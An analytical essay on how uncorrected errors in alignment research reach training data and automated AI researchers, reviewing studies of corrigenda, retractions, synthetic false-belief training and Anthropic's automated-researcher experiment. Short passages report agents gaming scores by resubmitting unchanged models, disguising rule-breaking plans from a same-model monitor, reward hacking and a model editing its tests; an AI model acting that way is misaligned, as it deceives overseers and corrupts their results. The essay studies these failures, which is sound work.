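Of the 124 errors in EU law that appeared on web pages, 113 were on sites outside the EU's own. An official body that issues a corrigendum can't edit a law firm's website. The errata show the same problem, though less clearly. One standard mistakenly allowed a connection to start with a "larger" data window instead of a "smaller" one. Of the 60 copied errors, Gracia found only two whose corrected text also appeared in a page saved after someone had reported the error. But under a stricter rule for dating the errata, only two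 of the 60 still counted, mostly because an administrative change in 2019 had updated the dates of many records.

The retracted papers are the closest match to alignment research. About a third of those Gracia searched for were in peS2o. For 115 of the 145 papers in a checked sample, the dataset contained no mention of the retraction. These papers had been through a formal process that produced a notice and an entry in a public database, but most of the notices didn't reach the training data.

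### What models say about corrected passages

Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected versions of an EU law. Five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba answered them without access to documents. More than half of the 295 answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous version. Only one answer was that the model did not know.

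A model guessing at random between the two versions would be wrong 50% of the time, and with so few questions, the models' true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Their answers are therefore of little use for deciding which version applies, though the result doesn't show that models prefer the error. On questions about scope, they were wrong in 53% of committed answers, compared with 32% on all other questions.

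In a second test, the models saw both versions side by side and had to pick the one that applies. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and telling them which law the text came from made no difference. The four larger models usually chose whichever passage came second, doing so in 82% to 95% of cases. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and with "original text" or "corrigendum", those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but Mistral 7B, the smallest model, did so only 65% of the time.

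The labelled test was easy, since anyone who knows what a corrigendum is can answer without reading the passages. It is still encouraging that the larger models used the label reliably. But the label was in the question, so the test doesn't show whether a label in the training data would help in the same way.

The errors appear in both the training data and the models' answers, but Gracia's study doesn't show that the models learned them from the data. Gracia compared a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources with the more general model it was built from. If the legal dataset had taught the model the errors, it should have assigned the erroneous passages a higher probability than the general model did. Gracia had predicted a gap of at least five percentage points, but the legal model gave the erroneous version the higher probability in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, and the general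 model did so in 54.6%.

There are other reasons for caution. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the questions, judged the answers and did all the readings. Two other AI systems reviewed its grades for the severity of errors, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked a few examples. Gracia set a pass mark for each step in advance, typically agreement on 27 of 30 random cases, and six of these checks failed. The rule for finding errors in EurlexResources scored 24 at first, and Gracia changed it before it scored 30 on a new sample. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool and markets itself as a way to manage company knowledge, so the company would benefit if the problem were large. But Gracia published the failed checks and lost bets along with the data, which makes the rest easier to trust.

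### Famous retractions that models miss

A retraction that made the news should be easier for a model to learn about than a corrigendum. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. All the papers were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave the models, which had no web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

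OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 missed 84%, and DeepSeek R1 missed 88%. When a model identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for the retraction. The models' "no" answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, as if the models had only checked the text for a notice. The prompt's wording, "from its title and abstract", may have encouraged this, so the models may have learned of more retractions than they reported.

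Using a second model to check the first wouldn't have helped much. All three models missed the same 125 papers, when about 98 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. All three recognised the same 14, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Thelwall thinks overlapping training data is a reasonable explanation.

The models rarely labeled a sound paper as retracted. Given titles and abstracts from eight journals, they did so 28 times, against 48,803 correct answers. These false alarms probably didn't come from detecting real flaws, since in a follow-up test the models reported clear errors in most of the papers. Even this low rate is a problem because retractions are so uncommon. If ten papers in every 10,000 are retracted, models like these would correctly flag one or two of the ten and wrongly flag about six of the others.

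The eight journals happened to include three papers that had actually been retracted, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, including this label, the models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts. They also did well on the corrigenda when the text included the label.

### Whether a warning helps during training

A label in the training data may have much less effect than one in the question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents, written by another model, that treated a single false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

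The team counted the model as believing a claim if it also used the claim in related tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven, and defended it when challenged. By this standard, the training usually worked for plausible claims but less well for blatantly false ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

The researchers then added a warning to the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts, and another called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could still interpret the warnings, and it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

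One approach did stop the model from absorbing even plausible false claims. The researchers put the claims into conversations and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model no longer acted as though it believed them. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

This result is worrying because it suggests that a note at the top of a post may not stop a model from learning the error below it. But half of the training text was about one claim, and the model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to learn it. The cheating post might appear in a pretraining corpus only a few times among billions of pages. Also, each false document supported its claim throughout, whereas someone correcting a post may have changed the number in the text as well as adding a note.

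### Whether models trust reliable sources more

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the attribution made no difference to what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on certain tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

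Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can learn which sources to rely on. They gave famous people random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and trained a model on statements about who each alias stood for. Every statement began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements with the first string always agreed with other training text about the same alias, and statements with the second never did.

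In the next stage, the model saw statements about new aliases that began with the same two strings, but it had no other text to check them against. It still absorbed more of the statements that began with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have learned the difference from how well the earlier statements with each string matched the rest of its data. The effect was small but larger in bigger models. In one test, the model also learned more from statements with a new string than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

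The two results are compatible because Krasheninnikov's team gave the model evidence that one source was more reliable, while Slocum's team only made the documents look more respectable. A model could in principle learn that posts with a certain kind of notice are unreliable, if enough other text contradicted those posts and the notices looked alike. But corrections on LessWrong have no standard form, so a model has no consistent signal to learn.

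### Text about AI that changes how models behave

Alignment research is unusual because language models are often its subject. A model trained on it may learn both claims about AI systems and expectations about how they act.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third and fourth, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

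| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used to write the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that none of them had covered. The evidence that stories of bad behaviour do harm is weaker. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the first set of questions, to about what random choice would give, and had no effect on the second. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets, but it removed good examples along with bad ones.

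Further training to make the models helpful and safe reduced the differences between them but didn't eliminate them. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with extra good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When the researchers added the bad examples near the end of the first stage instead, some of the harm lasted.

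The models were small and answered questions with two options, and each version was trained only once because of the cost. The study measured how models choose, not whether they believe particular research findings, so its results are a poor guide to what happens when a paper is wrong. The 8% and 31% versions of the cheating post both describe a model that edits its tests, so correcting the number probably wouldn't change whatever effect the post has on behaviour.

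The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* warns people who train on it that its LessWrong posts are "overweighted" towards doom and existential risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers filtering such material out of training data, but notes that this could make AI systems worse at helping with alignment research. It suggests training a separate version for that work, with stricter safeguards. Filtering by topic would also remove critiques along with the claims they criticise. A model that had never read about coherence theorems would have no misconceptions about them, but it couldn't help settle the dispute over them.

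### What carries over to alignment posts

The 95.5% figure probably doesn't apply to forum posts, because forum authors can correct the original page, which the EU doesn't do. The next crawler to visit will then save the correction along with the text. This makes janus's prominent note better suited to training data than an official corrigendum. But few corrections are placed so close to the text they correct. Every new copy of Yudkowsky's essay on coherence repeats its strong claim, while Thornley's critique is on another page that may not pass the same filters.

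It is also uncertain whether labels help. A corrigendum always overrides the law it corrects, so a model can rely on the label alone. A label such as "Critique, 2023" is less reliable because a critique can be wrong even if it is newer than the work it criticizes. For example, a model that always adopted the newest page's position on whether RLHF causes mode collapse would have changed its answer twice.

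Models may do better when they can work out the answer for themselves. A capable model that has read both accounts of the best-of-n formula could try the example with two answers and find that the formula only gives an upper bound. Without a reliable source, it couldn't work out whether the right period for the French directive is one year or two, how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, or whether the true rate of cheating was 8% or 31%. Losing a correction should therefore do the most damage when the error is in a report of an experiment or event.

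A claim that many posts repeat could also outweigh one careful critique if consistency between documents matters more than who wrote them, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' work. But Thornley gives fourteen examples of the coherence claim, far fewer than 2,000 documents, and nobody knows how well the result holds for a few documents in a huge corpus.

Web search would help in some of these cases because the model could read the current version of a page. It would find janus's note there, but it would find the objections to the coherence essay only if it also searched for critiques.

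A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could collect posts whose authors had publicly admitted a plain error, write a question about each, and ask several models without web access. They would also need similar questions about claims that nobody has had to correct, to find out whether the models do worse on corrected claims or are just bad at details. Gracia didn't include such questions. If researchers used an openly published training corpus, they could also check which versions of each post it contained. They would have to leave out disputes like the one over coherence or score them differently, perhaps by whether the model mentions the dispute.

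## What automated alignment researchers inherit and which errors they can find

A language model that has learned a false claim about alignment may mislead someone who asks about it. An automated alignment researcher could do more damage by designing experiments around the claim and writing papers that later models learn from. The worry that mistakes will build up like this depends on four premises:

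1. Automated researchers take many of their assumptions from the existing literature.
2. Some of those assumptions are wrong, and the text doesn't mark them as wrong.
3. The agents' own research doesn't expose the mistakes.
4. Copies of the same model share the mistakes, so one copy is unlikely to catch what another has missed.

If all of this is true, a thousand agents could each write a paper that depends on the same error. But starting from a false assumption does little harm if experiments quickly expose it.

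Some errors remain unmarked. Yudkowsky's essay on coherence has no note about the objections to it, several papers present the best-of-n formula as exact, and models without web access rarely have information about journal retractions. Nobody seems to have counted how many such errors would affect an automated researcher's work.

### What the agents took from the literature

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how closely automated researchers follow earlier work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that tried to fix ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

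Each agent read the survey that the librarian agents had compiled, proposed a training method, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on a benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and a perfect score. Raising a benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap.

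The agents stayed close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to "the dominant literature". But the agents could also see which methods were scoring well and may have copied them.

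Reading earlier work seems to have helped. When the team removed the literature review, the score for sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but they ran each version only once.

The survey had little room for criticism. According to the appendix of the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, each entry explained a method's main idea, when it would or wouldn't help, and how to reproduce it. No part of an entry was reserved for failed replications or published objections. But one of the four librarians covered the pitfalls of the usual measurements, so some criticism could have reached the agents that way.

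### When a benchmark exposes a bad assumption

A false belief about a training method wouldn't have lasted long in this experiment. If a librarian had copied the 8% figure from the cheating post into the survey, an agent working on reward hacking might have built a method around the warning, found after half an hour on one GPU that the score barely moved, and tried something else.

The agents did change methods when another worked better. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests) and concealed uncertainty, they started with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation once it scored higher.

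A comparison with human researchers is further evidence that feedback can correct a bad start. The team recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it.

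Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and people's results as directly comparable, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Anthropic's announcement is less careful. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. This appears to be the paper's comparison of the average human idea with the average of the agents' *best* ideas.

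The team then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups had similar final scores. Every run began with a survey of human research, so this result doesn't show that human knowledge was useless. For three of the seven faults, no human idea had both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects. The agents could abandon an idea after a fair try, and starting from a poor one apparently did no lasting harm.

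A benchmark is much less likely to expose a mistake in the benchmark itself. For power-seeking, the agents trained partly against MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, and the held-out test used other games from the same collection. If MACHIAVELLI is a poor measure of power-seeking, both scores could have improved without the model becoming safer.

The team also tested the methods with Petri, a tool that generates new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and they nearly always did well there too. This is better evidence, because nobody had used the Petri scores to choose the methods. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and graded the Petri conversations, so it could miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

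The check for side effects was weak. According to the blog version's appendix, it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. IFEval scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A single drop of ten points might be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain why scores fell with every method.

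Readers may not learn about this, because the two copies of the study and its announcement describe it differently. The abstract of the PDF on Anthropic's site says that the agents fixed the faults "while preserving general capability". The arXiv copy, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says "largely preserving", and its title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Anthropic's announcement says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". A librarian agent that surveys this study next year could copy any of these three descriptions.

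### Work that no benchmark can judge

Much of alignment research has no score that an agent can try to raise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the most difficult cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one.

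Suppose an agent assumes, as many researchers did, that any AI that avoids dominated choices must maximise expected utility. The agent could write a long and sensible paper about how such an AI would respond to shutdown. No benchmark result would contradict the assumption, and human reviewers who had read the same essays as the agent might not notice the error.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that people make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. They corrected the error because they could keep testing the idea. In alignment, the decisive test may be to deploy an AI and see whether it misbehaves, and by then it could be too late to correct the research.

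They also expect AI-written errors to be harder to spot. If developers train an agent to write research that people approve of, the agent will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, but not the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured whether reviewers catch fewer errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work of the same difficulty.

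Some early evidence suggests that people struggle to review this kind of work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got a biased or incorrect impression of what had happened. The models also tended to raise the score they were given in ways that missed the point of the task.

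Progress on benchmarks may not carry over to conceptual work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work, so training on experimental results and proofs wouldn't produce a good scientist unless skill at conceptual work happened to come with it. The commenter added that this would give companies a commercial reason to develop the skill, which would also help alignment.

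### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to pursue is one of these conceptual skills, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each one, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements with a partner.

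Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgements in which the first researcher was strongly confident. The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time.

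The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Some changed their preferences considerably when the team swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

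Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats the team tried. In the main format, its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting. The weakest model scored about 41%, which seems worse than guessing but may be due to chance because there were so few pairs.

It is less clear that the researchers were right. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter under the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which were worthwhile. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would also inherit any mistakes they all make.

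*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with papers that human researchers later released. An idea that matches no later paper might still be good even if nobody pursued it. But when experts judged such ideas without knowing who had produced them, they rated the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models hadn't anticipated. This comparison somewhat favours people, since every human paper in it describes finished work.

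### Whether copies make the same mistakes

Agreement among ten agents is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each report evidence that a new AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, all ten studies will pass an unsafe AI. If the theory is right, each study still has a 30% chance of passing an unsafe AI, independently of the others. The chance that n studies all pass an unsafe AI is then

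0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ

This is 37% for one study, 12% for three, and just over 10% for ten. Treating the ten studies as independent would instead give 0.37¹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. An eleventh study based on the same theory would add almost no information, but even a mediocre test of the theory itself could add a lot.

The numbers above are invented, but tests of AI reviewers suggest that copies of one model share some blind spots. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in published papers, running each model eight times. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 18.4% chance of finding each error, four attempts would have found about 56%. Extra copies helped a lot, but less than equally skilled independent reviewers would have. Part of the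 shortfall may be because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. The three models that Thelwall tested all missed the same 125 retractions.

Oversight of the agents in Anthropic's experiment had a similar problem, because the monitor that checked them for cheating was another instance of the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and in others it had disguised a plan that broke the rules. These detections show that a model can recognise some misconduct by its own copies. A monitor from another company might or might not have found more.

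People also follow each other, so the agents should be compared with a human baseline. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 on sycophancy and 42 on power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the team required agents to propose something unusual, the scores rose to 64 and 66, and the methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. On Petri, the results were much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. Researchers can therefore change the agents' tendency to converge, at least partly, through instructions.

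A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that varied methods aren't enough if everyone accepts the same description of the problem. The commenter's example is aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. By this account, engineers kept testing whether the automation met its specification, and researchers from outside the field had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing. More agents with the same training as the engineers would presumably have run more of the same tests.

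A direct experiment on inherited errors looks possible. Researchers could plant a plausible false finding in the survey that a team of agents reads, then count how many of the agents' papers rely on it. They could repeat this with a mix of models, with and without a benchmark, and with a short note correcting the false finding. Such a study would test all the premises together, including whether the correction makes any difference.

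### AI reviewers as a way to clean up the literature

Automated researchers could also find mistakes that people have missed for years. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that those doing empirical work could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate other research. Automated researchers would also have time for tedious work, such as redoing the counts from someone else's logs.

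Several studies have tried to measure how well models find errors. Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers released in 2024 or later, containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. A model's error report counted as correct only if it gave the right location and described the right problem. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, and let each model list up to five problems per paper.

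| Test | System | Known errors found | Reported problems judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (2025) | o3 | 21% | 6% |
| Withdrawn papers (2025) | o3, reading the PDF | 48% | About 30% |
| Withdrawn papers (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the PDF | 39% | About 35% |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable. On SPOT, any reported error that wasn't on the list counted as a false alarm. For the withdrawn papers, two AI judges read each paper and decided whether the reported problem was real. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* presents the resulting figure as only a rough estimate.

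Differences in subject matter probably explain part of the gap between the hit rates. About half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics, whereas SPOT included 27 cases of duplicated or manipulated images, none of which o3 found. Over four attempts, o3 found 63% of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs.

These scores are out of date, because both tests used models from the first half of 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, especially at mathematics, so current ones should find many more errors.

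A later study shows why a test with artificial errors can be too optimistic. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a review system that reads a paper three times before commenting. They had another model insert contradictions into 257 conference papers, producing 1,164 altered versions. When the system wrote four reviews of each version, at least one of them identified more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims. The system found fewer of the contradictions in minor details.

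On withdrawn papers with real errors, the same system identified the exact problem only 16% of the time, or 26% if similar criticisms are counted. This is not evidence that AI reviewers got worse after 2025, because the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, itself a 2025 model, and wrote general reviews instead of concentrating on errors. It also analysed only the main text, up to ten pages, so it could miss later mistakes. The three older review systems in the comparison identified the exact problem even less often, between 2% and 9% of the time.

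### False alarms

An AI reviewer that reports too many problems is almost as unhelpful as one that finds none. Thelwall gave three models the full text of published articles. They were supposed to report only clear errors in the research methods and leave out uncertain ones. Depending on the journal, Google's Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of articles, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B in 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 in 58% to 86%.

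Thelwall checked claims about 30 articles by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Only two looked like serious problems, and both were too complicated for Thelwall to settle. Most long papers probably contain some small mistake, so reporting an error in a paper isn't always wrong. But flagging nearly every paper doesn't help anyone decide which ones to distrust.

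Sorting through false alarms would be the main burden of checking a whole forum. At o3's 2025 price of about six cents a paper, reading all of the roughly 46,000 LessWrong posts would have cost about $3,000. If it had reported as many problems per post as it did per withdrawn paper, it would have produced about 220,000 reports. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. Better models would reduce the number of reports, as would starting with the few hundred posts that other research relies on most.

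A good way to filter the reports is to require evidence that someone can check quickly, such as a counterexample, a corrected calculation, or a short program that reproduces the bug. An AI reviewer that claimed the best-of-n formula was inexact could attach the example with two answers, and a person could confirm it with a calculator in a minute or two. Filtering the reports with a second model would work less well, because it might share the first one's misconceptions.

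Giving automated researchers access to the underlying data would help them find errors more than making them better readers would. No model can find the bug in the cheating experiment by reading a post that doesn't include the script or the logs. An agent with both could recount all the runs and find the mistake.

Automated research may be easier to check than human research in this respect. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in an important way or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Few forum posts come with a comparable record.

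### Machine-checked proofs

False alarms are much less of a problem in formal mathematics. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and already accepted results. Writing a proof in this form used to take so long that people rarely did it for large results.

In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd-order theorem, a major result in the mathematics of symmetry, after about six years of work. AI agents have since made such work much faster.

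Proofs in alignment theory are far shorter, so the same approach should be practical there. A commenter under *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggested that a person and a model write a Lean specification of an alignment result together, then have agents try to satisfy it. The commenter argued that the score would then match the purpose of the task exactly and agents would have no judge to fool. This is true only if the specification describes what people care about, and writing a specification for "this AI won't resist shutdown" may be harder than finding the proof.

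The disputes over alignment theorems show that a proof checker could help by making researchers state their conditions explicitly. For example, a proof that the best-of-n formula is exact would fail without the condition that no two answers can be the same, so anyone trying to prove it would have to add that condition to the theorem. Researchers could still ignore the condition, but they couldn't say it was only implicit.

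An attempt in Lean to derive the broad coherence claim from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would fail. That failure might have revealed the gap between the theorem and the claim years earlier, if anyone had thought the claim needed a formal proof.

Turner's theorem about power-seeking would presumably pass a proof checker, since the checker can't detect that readers will apply the theorem to trained systems.

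### Which claims each method can reach

| Kind of claim | Example | What could find an error | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | The theorem on optimal policies | A proof checker | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems |
| A formula | The distance for best-of-n sampling | An AI reviewer that tries small examples | How much earlier results depended on it |
| An experiment with code and logs | The cheating experiment, if the researcher had posted everything | An agent that reruns the analysis | Whether the result holds for other models and tasks |
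| An experiment without them | The cheating post alone | An AI reviewer, but only if the text is inconsistent | Whether the reported numbers are right |
| A statement about a source | "The theorems show that agents must maximise expected utility" | A model that reads the cited source | Whether the source itself is right |
| A forecast or conceptual argument | Capable AIs will come to have nearly complete preferences | Critics with different assumptions | Usually the main question |
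| An anecdote | The wedding parties | Someone who was there | Most details, if no records survive |

Comparing claims with their sources may be the best use of AI reviewers on alignment forums today. It requires no new experiments or skill at choosing research directions, and a person can check each reported mismatch by reading two passages. It could have caught the misuse of the coherence theorems and the citations that treat janus's observations of text-davinci-002 as evidence about RLHF.

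Conceptual arguments are the hardest to check, and inherited mistakes could last longest in them. An AI reviewer can still help by listing an argument's assumptions and finding the best published objections to each. But someone then has to decide whether the objections succeed, and results on TASTE suggest that neither models nor experienced researchers yet make judgments of this kind very consistently.

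## Proposed repairs: journals, replication tracks and labelled corrections

At a journal, editors decide whether an objection succeeds, and alignment now has its own journal. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. Other proposals would add a track to the big conferences, pay for reviews of work already online, or attach standard labels to corrections.

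### How the Alignment Journal works

The journal has eight senior editors, who usually recruit an action editor to run the review of each paper. It lists papers under review on its home page, and any researcher can volunteer to review one. This should help catch errors, because volunteers probably care whether the paper they chose is right.

The journal also pays its reviewers. A formula that the Alignment Journal proposed before launch starts with $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and doubles this for an excellent review. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a summary for readers. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review that arrives two weeks early and comes with the summary would earn

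2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

The organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The formula rewards thorough reviews but doesn't directly reward finding errors. Someone has to judge which reviews are excellent, and a careful review of a sound paper can look much like a careless review of a flawed one, because neither reports a mistake. Some well-qualified reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity, which the organisers concede is a much weaker incentive.

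The published summary is the more original idea. One reviewer writes 150 to 500 words on what the paper does, its strengths and weaknesses, and how it relates to earlier work, and the journal publishes this with the paper. Readers can therefore see the reviewers' criticism from the first day. If the essay on coherence had come with such a summary, one sentence about completeness could have warned readers that the theorems didn't support its main claim.

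Authors don't have to endorse the summary, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it. The editor will try hard to find wording that both sides accept, which might soften some caveats.

A bigger gap concerns rejected papers. The journal requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, and it keeps the review discussion confidential. If reviewers find a fatal error and the journal rejects the paper, the preprint stays online without their criticism unless they choose to post it publicly, as they may under the tentative rules. A reader could work out from the public list that the journal reviewed the paper and never published it, but the list wouldn't give the reason.

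### The trial at ODYSSEY

The organisers had already tried paid reviews and published summaries at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the summary. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so the total, including the summary, was roughly $850 per paper.

One summary, of a paper by Abram Demski on decision theory, warned that the theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny" and pointed to the assumption that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Another called a paper's main result a fairly straightforward extension of known work, though still useful. People tend to drop qualifications like these when they repeat a result. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but they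 rarely did.

The first reviews arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. This could mean a journal should pay for the whole discussion, not only the first report, but the conference deadline may also explain the prompt first reviews. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme. They also gave no comparison with unpaid reviewers, so we can't tell from the trial whether payment led anyone to find more errors.

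### Refutations, replications and later corrections

According to the Alignment Journal's scope statement, "Negative results are in scope and we would like more of them." These include counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason. A proof that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound would fit well, as would a paper showing that the coherence theorems assume completeness.

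The cheating experiment probably wouldn't qualify for the journal. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and they will generally reject a test of how models behave unless it comes with a theoretical or conceptual advance. They would presumably object to a correction of such a test for the same reason.

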